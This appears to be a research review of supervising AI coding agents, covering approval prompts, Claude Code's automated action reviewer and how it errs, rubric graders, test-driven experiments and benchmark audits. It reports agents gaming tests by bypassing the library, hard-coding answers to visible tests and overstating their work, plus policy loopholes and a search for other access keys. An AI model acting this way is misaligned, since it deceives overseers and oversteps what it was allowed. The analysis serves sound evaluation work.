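Clearer and fewer approval prompts might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested both with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, all described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group,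 a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
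| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The first two groups let 94% and 97% of the necessary actions through, so approval reduced capability only slightly here. The rules led to fewer prompts but also blocked fewer unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. The difference between rules and automated review could also be due to chance.

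People in Yan's study refused actions far more often than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, and might have wanted to refuse more than a third of the actions. A single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones is much easier to miss.

### Letting software approve routine actions

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's answer, a model that reviews the agent's actions and interrupts the user only occasionally. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. For most other actions, a quick check flags anything that looks risky, and a slower check reconsiders what was flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something the user never authorised. It should block actions such as searching for other access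 keys after a login fails, which PocketOS's agent did.

The second check reduces needless refusals. Among 10,000 actions from Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one needless refusal (1 − 0.996^200), if the errors are independent. A refusal doesn't end the task, because the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

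Adding the second check reduced needless refusals but let through more dangerous actions. The two checks together allowed 17% of actions in which an agent had really gone too far, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. Because the test included only 52 such actions, the true figure for the combined checks could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

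In the later experiment with paid testers, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that chose to adopt it may differ from the rest. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the comparison is with people who click through prompts, not with careful reviewers. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

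A sandbox like the one where Vercel's data agent runs commands also reduces the need for approval, because mistakes there affect only copies. For actions that affect real systems, it may be better to ask people for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Users surely reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections suggest that people do read a proposal when it covers a whole piece of work.

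## Giving the agent a test to pass: Microsoft's software library experiment

An agent given a success criterion can keep checking and improving its work, but it may meet the criterion and neglect the rest of the request. In an experiment at Microsoft, agents that could run a set of tests passed nearly all of them, but in more than half of those runs they left out or bypassed part of the product they were supposed to build.

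### Checking work against a rubric

Anthropic offers developers a feature called Outcomes, which checks an agent's work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes how it works:

1. The developer sends a description of the task and the rubric, and the agent starts work.
2. A separate grader checks the result against each criterion. It has its own context window, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it.
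3. If the work falls short, the grader explains which criteria failed and the agent revises it.
4. The loop ends when the grader is satisfied or the agent reaches the limit, which is three rounds by default and 20 at most.

Suppose the agent has to produce a CSV file of product prices. "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" is a usable criterion, because two graders would almost always agree on whether the file meets it. "The data looks good" is too vague. One grader might look for missing prices and another for tidy formatting, so the verdict would vary from one round to the next. Anthropic's sample rubric for a financial model contains both kinds of criteria. A grader can easily check that revenue projections cover at least five years, but whether the growth assumptions are "reasonable" depends on the grader.

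Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over "a standard prompting loop", with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point figure is the best result from Anthropic's own tests, and the announcement doesn't specify the tasks or the number of runs.

The figure also combines the effect of the rubric with the effect of extra attempts. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and a perfect grader lets it retry each failure once, its success rate rises to 84% (1 − 0.4²), even if it learns nothing from the rubric. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the standard loop allowed. A fairer test would allow both agents the same number of revisions but give only one of them a rubric.

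Graders make mistakes too. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering judgment, compared three model graders with software engineers on 293 verdicts, each about a single criterion. Each model agreed with an engineer 85% to 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did. The true agreement may be lower, because when all three models agreed, the engineers saw that verdict before giving their own.

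Disagreements also add up over a whole rubric. A task in this benchmark has about six criteria that can each fail an attempt. If a grader agrees with an engineer 86% of the time on each criterion, independently of the others, the two will agree on all six about 40% of the time (0.86^6).

Occasional wrong rejections did little harm in Cuadron and Gupta's test with long series of programming requests, but repeated ones can do more. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes web-development agents that repeatedly received wrong verdicts from a model running the tests. The agents repaired code that already worked and used up their rounds of feedback before they reached the real faults.

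### The task and the 222 tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had agents rebuild a table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts for products such as Office and Teams. Users can select and sort the table's rows, resize its columns and navigate it by keyboard. Microsoft wrote the original for React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to reproduce it for Angular, another such framework.

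The agents had to deliver a library, a package of code that programmers can build into their own applications. The instructions in every run specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out a one-off demonstration. The agents could read and run the original, so they had little reason to guess what the table should do.

The 222 tests operate the table in a browser. One clicks a column header twice and checks that the rows are in descending order. A library has no page of its own, so the tests need a demonstration page that displays the table. The page should get its sorting from the library, as a customer's application would. But the tests only check what happens on the screen, so they also pass if the sorting code is in the page itself.

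The researchers gave agents one of three sets of instructions:

- **No tests.** The agent checked its own work and decided when to stop.
- **Tests with a caution.** The agent could run the tests as often as it liked but saw only their names and whether they passed. The instructions told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the caution.** The instructions told the agent to run the tests, fix whatever failed, and stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

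Both agents were versions of GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each agent ran three times with each set of instructions, for 18 runs in total.

### What the agents delivered

The table shows how many tests each run passed. It also shows how many of four parts of the component (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) were missing from the library or bypassed by the demonstration page.

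| Instructions | Opus 4.7: tests passed | Opus 4.7: parts missing or bypassed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: parts missing or bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed 67% to 85% of the tests. The agents had written their own unit tests, which check pieces of code in isolation and miss faults that appear only when someone uses the table. One Opus agent considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough, and its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

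With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In four of them, all by Opus, all four parts of the page also came from the library. Opus averaged only 177 without the tests, which shows how useful a good criterion can be.

In the other seven high-scoring runs, the agent wrote at least one of the four parts directly into the demonstration page. These runs scored just as high, so a customer who looked only at the test results could not tell the two groups apart.

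### Finding the unused code

Ma and colleagues found the difference by auditing the code. For each of the four parts, they checked whether the library had working code and whether the page called it. The 12 runs with access to the tests had 48 parts to check. The page bypassed the library's code in 12 cases, and in 8 the library had no working code for that part.

To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. One Opus run and one GPT-5.5 run had each passed all 29 column-resizing tests. With the resizing code disabled, Opus's library failed 12 of them, while GPT-5.5's still passed all 29 because the page was resizing the columns itself.

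They repeated this for all 12 bypassed parts, and no test result changed. As a comparison, they disabled three parts that the page did use, and between 7 and 15 tests failed each time.

This check shows that the page did not use the library's code, but not that the code was bad. The researchers could have tested the bypassed code by building new pages that called it, as they did for the libraries from the runs without tests, but they report no such scores for the bypassed parts. Some of this code might work well, but a customer can't tell from the near-perfect score.

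The agents' own reports did not help identify the problem. One GPT-5.5 agent said it had implemented standalone parts, sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

### The two agents, and the run that ignored the tests

GPT-5.5 bypassed or left out parts of the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, whether or not it was given the caution. Opus did so in two of its six such runs, both without the caution.

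The caution may have helped Opus, but three runs with it and three without are too few to tell. Even if the caution made no difference, there would be a one-in-five chance that both problem runs fell in the group without it. The researchers also removed some advice about how to work when they removed the caution, so the caution was not the only difference between the two sets of instructions.

In its sixth run with access to the tests, GPT-5.5 opened the test tool's help text once but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes. Its library contained all four parts but passed only 161 tests, much like the libraries from the runs without tests. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 studies and related records, also warns that supplying tests doesn't ensure that a model follows them.

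Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests, not just having access to them, leads agents to neglect the library. This run fits that explanation, but it is a single case, and the agent chose to ignore the tests. The agent also did much less work than the others, which may also have affected the result.

The tests changed Opus's work even when the library remained in use. In its three runs without the tests, Opus wrote 10 or 11 files of unit tests and included the file needed to publish an Angular library. In all six runs with the tests, it omitted both, although a programmer maintaining the library would want them.

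### How much 18 runs can show

The experiment covers one component and two agents, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often, which Ma and colleagues also leave open.

The table makes the comparison with the runs without tests look more even than it was. The researchers wrote the demonstration pages for those runs themselves and made them call the library, so these pages could not bypass it. One of the Opus libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, but the table shows no missing parts for it. The pages also affected the scores. One page at first supplied navigation that the agent's library lacked, and removing that navigation lowered the score from 170 to 148.

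There is therefore strong evidence that an agent can get a near-perfect score even when the library is unused or missing, but weaker evidence that access to the tests caused the agent to neglect the library.

A larger study points to the same conclusion. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping records separately, and a hidden test checks both in one query.

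The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Stronger models had smaller gaps. The worst gaps were in large programs, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

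Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, satisfying a measure without doing what it is supposed to measure. This probably overstates the amount of reward hacking, because combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time. An agent that honestly tried to build the whole database and made mistakes would show a gap too.

### Would a test of the library have fixed it?

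The instructions in every run already asked for a reusable library, so repeating the request would probably have changed little. The agents could quickly check how the table behaved, but they had no equally quick way to check whether the library was producing that behavior.

The most direct solution is for the tester to supply the demonstration page. If the page gets all its behaviour from the library and the agent can't edit the page, the agent can pass only by making the library work. The pages the researchers wrote for the runs without tests are close to this.

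Writing a page in advance limits the agents' freedom of design, because the tester has to know what the library's functions will be called and how they will work. The agents had made different choices about this, and the researchers needed up to 382 lines of extra code to connect a page to a library. To avoid this, the tester would have to specify the functions at the start, which would rule out other designs that might be just as good.

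Another option is to run the audit automatically after each attempt. If the audit only looks for calls to the library, a page could pass by calling the library's sorting function and ignoring the result. Disabling the function and checking that tests then fail is harder to get around. Ma and colleagues did not give any agent a criterion of this kind, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. It also would not have brought back the unit tests or the publishing file, which would need their own criteria.

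Some failures don't show up in any test of the finished code. In one task described by Heiner and colleagues, a user of a charity app asked whether people could split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure for this, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had seen the relevant code while working. The best response would have been to point this out and ask what the user needed.

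The benchmark catches this mistake because an experienced engineer wrote its rubric, which the agent never sees. The grader reads the agent's code and its final report, and treats test results only as evidence. The criteria can therefore be much broader than a set of tests, but someone who knows the software still has to think of them.

### When agents write their own tests

Few users will write 222 tests for a request, but an agent can derive tests from the acceptance criteria, the conditions the request says the work must meet. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works with ten agents and 73 software features. The agents built each feature in 2 to 10 stages, with acceptance criteria for each stage. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour, but the agents never learned the results.

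An agent's work passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages when its own checks covered every acceptance criterion, and in 42.1% when they covered only some. Stages that are easy to test might also be easy to program, so Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage. The gap barely changed, with pass rates of 50.4% for full coverage and 38.5% for partial coverage.

The comparison still doesn't prove that better coverage causes better code, because it is between different agents, and a stronger model may be better at both testing and programming. Opus 5.5 covered every criterion in 76.4% of stages and passed the hidden tests in 68.4%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 30.4% and 40.3%.

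*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers changed the instructions about writing tests. This made no statistically significant difference to the success of any of the four models, although it substantially changed how much computing three of them used. Depending on the model, the agents followed the instruction to start or stop writing tests in 37% to 93% of tasks. The experiment also varied only whether agents wrote tests, not how many of the criteria the tests covered.

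In the study by Wang and colleagues, 45% of stages still failed with full coverage. Many of these failures began with a mistake in an earlier stage that the agent had not noticed. An agent can also misread a requirement and put the same error into both the code and the test. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the agent writes code that counts from the day of the order. If its test also counts from that day, the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

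In 239 stages, the agent was not building on an earlier failure, covered every criterion and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. In 54.4% of these stages, it had misread the specification or used the wrong logic. Wang and colleagues examined 60 such failures and found that the specifications stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 and implied it in another 12. In the remaining 14, it followed from the existing code.

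An agent's own test results were weak evidence of whether its work would pass the hidden tests. The work passed them in 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing test and in 45.2% of those that ended with a failing one. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or older than its changes. It had first run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321.

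A test written by someone else is less likely to repeat the agent's misunderstanding, which is a good reason to use a separate grader, though that person can also be wrong.

### Criteria that reject good work

The flight-booking test that Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole belongs to τ2-bench, a successor to the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues. A distressed customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline doesn't allow, so the correct response in the benchmark is to refuse. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets any passenger upgrade to a higher cabin, and that passengers in higher cabins can change their flights. It proposed upgrading the customer and then changing the flight.

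Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but the more detailed account in Anthropic's system card for the model says that such solutions conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. In other conversations, the model got around the ban by cancelling the booking and making a new one.

Whether the benchmark was too strict depends on what the airline wants. If it bans changes so that people will buy more expensive tickets, a customer who pays for an upgrade is doing what it hoped for. If it wants no changes to these bookings, the agent should refuse. When Anthropic stated explicitly in the policy that these bookings could not be changed by any route, the model stopped looking for loopholes.

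Anthropic also fixed the airline tasks' treatment of loopholes, along with other errors in the tasks. The corrections revealed a difference between two models that the original criteria had almost entirely hidden. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while the older Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70.0% to 77.4%.

Other criteria are too strict by accident. Anthropic describes a benchmark, CORE-Bench, that marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991…. Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first and 95% after a researcher fixed several faults and gave the model a less constrained harness. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from each change. In another case, the research organisation METR asked agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it. Models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

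Anthropic recommends judging what an agent produced and not the steps it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. This is sensible advice, but designers need to define the product carefully. In Microsoft's experiment, a check of where the agent had put the sorting code would judge the product, even though it might look like a rule about method, because the code's location matters to a customer who wants to reuse it.

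### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

Overly strict tests are common even in carefully checked benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent sees a description of the bug but not the tests. Three engineers reviewed each of the benchmark's 500 problems before its release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

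OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. An agent that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails.
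- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. Such problems are similar to the ones that Pu and colleagues created by removing details from tasks.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further progress on the benchmark would have been hard to interpret.

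A model can still pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of problems or their solutions from memory. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had memorized more of the answers.

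OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. Human reviewers judged insufficient checking to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

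Several experiments on restricting agents use these two benchmarks, including GitHub's test of a shorter tool list. Their comparisons are more trustworthy than their absolute scores, because both versions of an agent are scored with the same faulty tests. But the faults can make a difference look smaller than it is. If 30% of tasks have tests that no solution can pass, an improvement of 5 percentage points on the remaining tasks appears as 3.5 points overall.

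## How many written rules an agent can use: studies of instruction files

Many software projects include an instruction file, in which developers describe the project and set rules for working on it. A coding agent receives this file at the start of every session. In the main experiment on these files, agents followed the instructions but solved about as many problems as they did without the files. The files help more when they contain information that the agent lacks. The more rules a file contains, the less likely an agent is to follow all of them.

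### Facts and rules

The most common names for these files are AGENTS.md, which many agents support, and CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, found a median length of 818 words per project. About 86% of projects include a description of the project, and half require the agent to verify its work before declaring it done.

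Instruction files can contain both facts, such as "The full test suite takes more than 20 minutes", and rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit". A fact is useful only if the agent doesn't know it and can't easily find it. An agent can list a project's folders by itself, for example, but it can't learn from the code that the company plans to replace its database next month. A rule restricts how the agent works, and may be worth having even if it doesn't help the agent finish the task.

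### The same tasks with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on two benchmarks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 problems from 11 popular Python projects that had no instruction files. The researchers built the second, CtxBench, from 138 bug fixes and new features in 12 less familiar Python projects whose developers had added instruction files.

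The agents attempted every task without an instruction file and with one that a model wrote using the setup command recommended by the agent's maker. On CtxBench, they also attempted the tasks with the developers' own file. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent's code passed all the tests.

| Agent | SWE-bench Lite: no file | Machine-written | CtxBench: no file | Machine-written | Developers' file |
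|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

On average, machine-written files lowered the success rate slightly and developers' files raised it by 2.4 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant. Machine-written files raised the cost of the work by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and developers' files raised it by about 19%.

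The experiment doesn't rule out a useful gain from the developers' files, since its p-value of 0.21 implies a plausible range from roughly a 1-point loss to a 6-point gain. The CtxBench tasks also came with unusually detailed descriptions, which left less for an instruction file to add. A language model had written these descriptions from the original bug reports and their solutions. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench reports in the same way, success rose by about 15 points.

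### The agents followed the rules

The agents' tool calls show that they did not ignore the files, which could otherwise have explained why they did no better. Agents used `uv`, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. When given instruction files, they also ran more tests and searched and read more files, which explains much of the added cost.

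This extra work didn't produce more correct solutions. When the researchers deleted the testing advice from the machine-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on CtxBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no clear change in success. Descriptions of the project's structure didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, because it searched for the instruction file and reread it even though the text was already in its prompt.

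However, the tests only measured whether the code worked. A team may also want rules that make agents follow its conventions, such as using `uv` so that every programmer has the same package versions, and the `uv` rule succeeded at that. The experiment is therefore evidence only against using rules to make an agent a better programmer.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar result with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Success rates with and without project information differed by less than 6 points, though 17 tasks are too few to detect a modest effect. Khatri also examined attempts that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent's code should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it only tried again after a failure. Better knowledge of the project would not have corrected this design mistake.

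A warning about slow tests did seem to save time. In a project whose file said that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. The result comes from only five tasks, so it could be chance, but without the warning an agent would have to run the suite to learn how slow it is.

### Vercel's documentation file

Vercel, which had improved its data agent by removing most of its tools, got a much larger gain from an instruction file. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test on Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites. Agents tended to write incorrect or outdated code because version 16 had added functions missing from the models' training data.

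Vercel first put the documentation in a skill, a package of instructions and documents that an agent can open when it needs them. It then tried an AGENTS.md file with an index of the documentation.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

In 56% of cases the agent never opened the skill. When told to use it, the agent opened it in more than 95% of cases. Agents told to open the skill first sometimes missed what the project itself needed, such as a change to a settings file. Agents did better when told to explore the project first.

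The index was only 8 kilobytes and listed the documents' locations, not their text, so the agent still had to open the right ones. The test therefore compares two ways of directing an agent to documentation, and the better one put the list in the prompt from the start. The file also included an instruction to rely on the documentation rather than on training, which may account for part of the gain.

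Vercel doesn't report the number of tasks, but all its percentages match fractions of 19. If there were 19 tasks, the agent solved nine more with the index than with no documentation, which is unlikely to be chance. It solved four more with the index than with the skill and an instruction, a difference that could be chance.

### Why the two results are compatible

Vercel's file led agents to information they lacked, while the files in the larger experiment mostly repeated what was already in the project. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting all the other documentation from the CtxBench projects. Machine-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

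Even this gain is far below Vercel's 47 points. An agent without documentation can learn a lot about a project from its code, but it can't easily guess how a new function in an outside framework works. Vercel also chose its tasks to require such functions. A team that uses a familiar framework should expect a much smaller benefit.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) supports Vercel's finding that agents often don't look up information available to them. It tested whether agents obey open-source projects' policies on AI contributions, and the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the relevant rule to them made most agents disclose AI involvement more often, with Sonnet 4.6 reaching 77%. But three of the four agents never refused a task that the policy required them to refuse, even when the prompt quoted the prohibition. Putting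 a rule in the prompt helps much more when the rule adds a step to the work than when it requires the agent to refuse the task.

### Outdated facts

An instruction that was useful when a developer wrote it can become harmful later. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might call for `print` to display messages in a project that had switched to a logging system.

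Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the harness presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as the result of a tool call. AI companies train models to give instructions priority over tool results so that malicious text in a web page or a file can't redirect an agent. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" also gets this priority, although it only records how the code looked when someone wrote the line.

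The researchers then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. Agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and every run passed its tests. But the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team has just adopted a new convention and not yet converted its old code, the same sentence would keep the agent following the old convention.

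### From 500 instructions to 5,000

An instruction file may contain more instructions than a model can follow, even if each one is correct. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. Of the 20 models tested, the best included 68% of the words when given 500.

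Compliance fell in three patterns as the list of required words grew. The strongest reasoning models were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. Others, such as GPT-4.1, lost accuracy steadily. The weakest dropped sharply after a few dozen words and levelled off at 7% to 15% accuracy. In most errors, the model left out a required word rather than using the wrong form of it.

These scores are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports a repeat of the test by Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents. In May 2026 the current models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of 5,000. Some models also failed in new ways. For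 example, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

Arize concludes that developers can now write much longer instructions, but acknowledges that it tested only whether the output included specified words. A rule such as "don't change the public interface without asking" is harder to follow, because the agent has to recognise when it applies.

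### The chance of following every rule

IFScale measures the share of rules a model follows, but a user may need the model to follow all of them. If GPT-5.5 includes 99% of 5,000 required words in a report, it leaves out about 50, so it's possible that none of its reports includes every word.

Errors compound across 50 rules as they do across the steps of a 50-step job. An agent that follows each of 50 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, follows all 50 in about 60% of runs (0.99^50). With 20 rules, the figure would be about 82%. If the agent followed each rule only 95% of the time, it would follow all 50 in about 8% of runs.

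The 60% estimate for 50 rules assumes that violations are independent, which they may not be. The agent would follow every rule in 99% of runs if all the violations happened in the same runs, but in only 50% if no two did. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested independence with 14 models on tasks with one to three constraints. Models satisfied both of two constraints 3 percentage points more often than independence predicts, and all of three constraints 6 points more often. Failures therefore tend to occur together, which would put the true figure for 50 rules somewhat above 60%.

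But this assumes the agent follows each rule as reliably in a long list as in a short one. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, a required first word, and other words to include or avoid. The table shows how often three of the models followed every rule.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
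|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

If violations are independent, Sonnet's result with 10 rules implies that it follows each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate it would follow all 40 rules in 77% of essays, but it did so in only 24%, which implies a rate of 96.5% per rule. The rate fell even though the added rules were individually easier than the five that appeared in every list. The rules may have interfered with each other, since an essay of limited length has less room for each additional required word. Rules for a coding agent may conflict less, and many won't apply to a given task.

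### Does position or length matter?

In the original IFScale test, models followed earlier instructions more often than later ones, and the difference was largest with 150 to 200 instructions. Above 300, errors were spread more evenly across the list. But *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 was better at including words from early in a list, while Llama 3 8B was better at including late ones.

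In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether a rule's position in a real instruction file affects how often an agent follows it. The rule told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Sonnet 4.6 did this in 67.7% of functions when the rule was near the top of a 250-line file and in 61.8% when it was at the bottom, a difference that could be due to chance. Putting important rules first takes no extra work, but it isn't a reliable way to get an agent to follow them.

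Extending the file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference either. The added lines were typical project information, and the test measured only one rule, so this doesn't contradict Eliav's result. A long file with a few rules may work as well as a short one.

The task mattered much more: Sonnet followed the rule in 84.4% of functions when it built a button and in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds that it followed the rule also fell over a session, by an average of 5.6% per function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would fall to about 69% ten functions later, although the decline was uneven and varied between tasks.

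### When to replace a rule with a check

A written rule is not dependable enough for an agent that leaves out a simple comment in a third of functions. A program can check for the comment after every change and return an error if it is missing, so the agent can add it even if it didn't follow the rule at first.

*ContextCov* (2026) describes software that creates such checks from an instruction file. It splits the file into separate constraints, has a language model rewrite each as a clear statement, and generates Python code to test it. Some checks inspect the code, and others monitor the agent as it works. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, reports that the software raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

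Enforcement seems most useful for process rules, which tell an agent how to work. With *ZORO* (2026), a system that enforces an agent's rules, compliance with process rules rose from 35% to 87%. Compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%, starting higher because agents can often infer these rules from existing code. Agents completed about as much of the requested software with ZORO as without it. Many of the remaining failures came from ambiguous rules, which agents followed literally without doing what the rules' writers meant.

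Some rules cannot be turned into automated checks. *TellOnce* (2026) tested 31 rules and found that software could not reliably judge 19 of them from what it could observe. It produced checks for 11 of the other 12 rules, and 8 of those checks passed every validation case. If about a quarter of the 50 rules in the earlier example became perfect checks, the agent would have 37 left to follow, and it would follow all of them in about 69% of runs instead of 60%. To raise that rate much further, the team would have to remove some rules.

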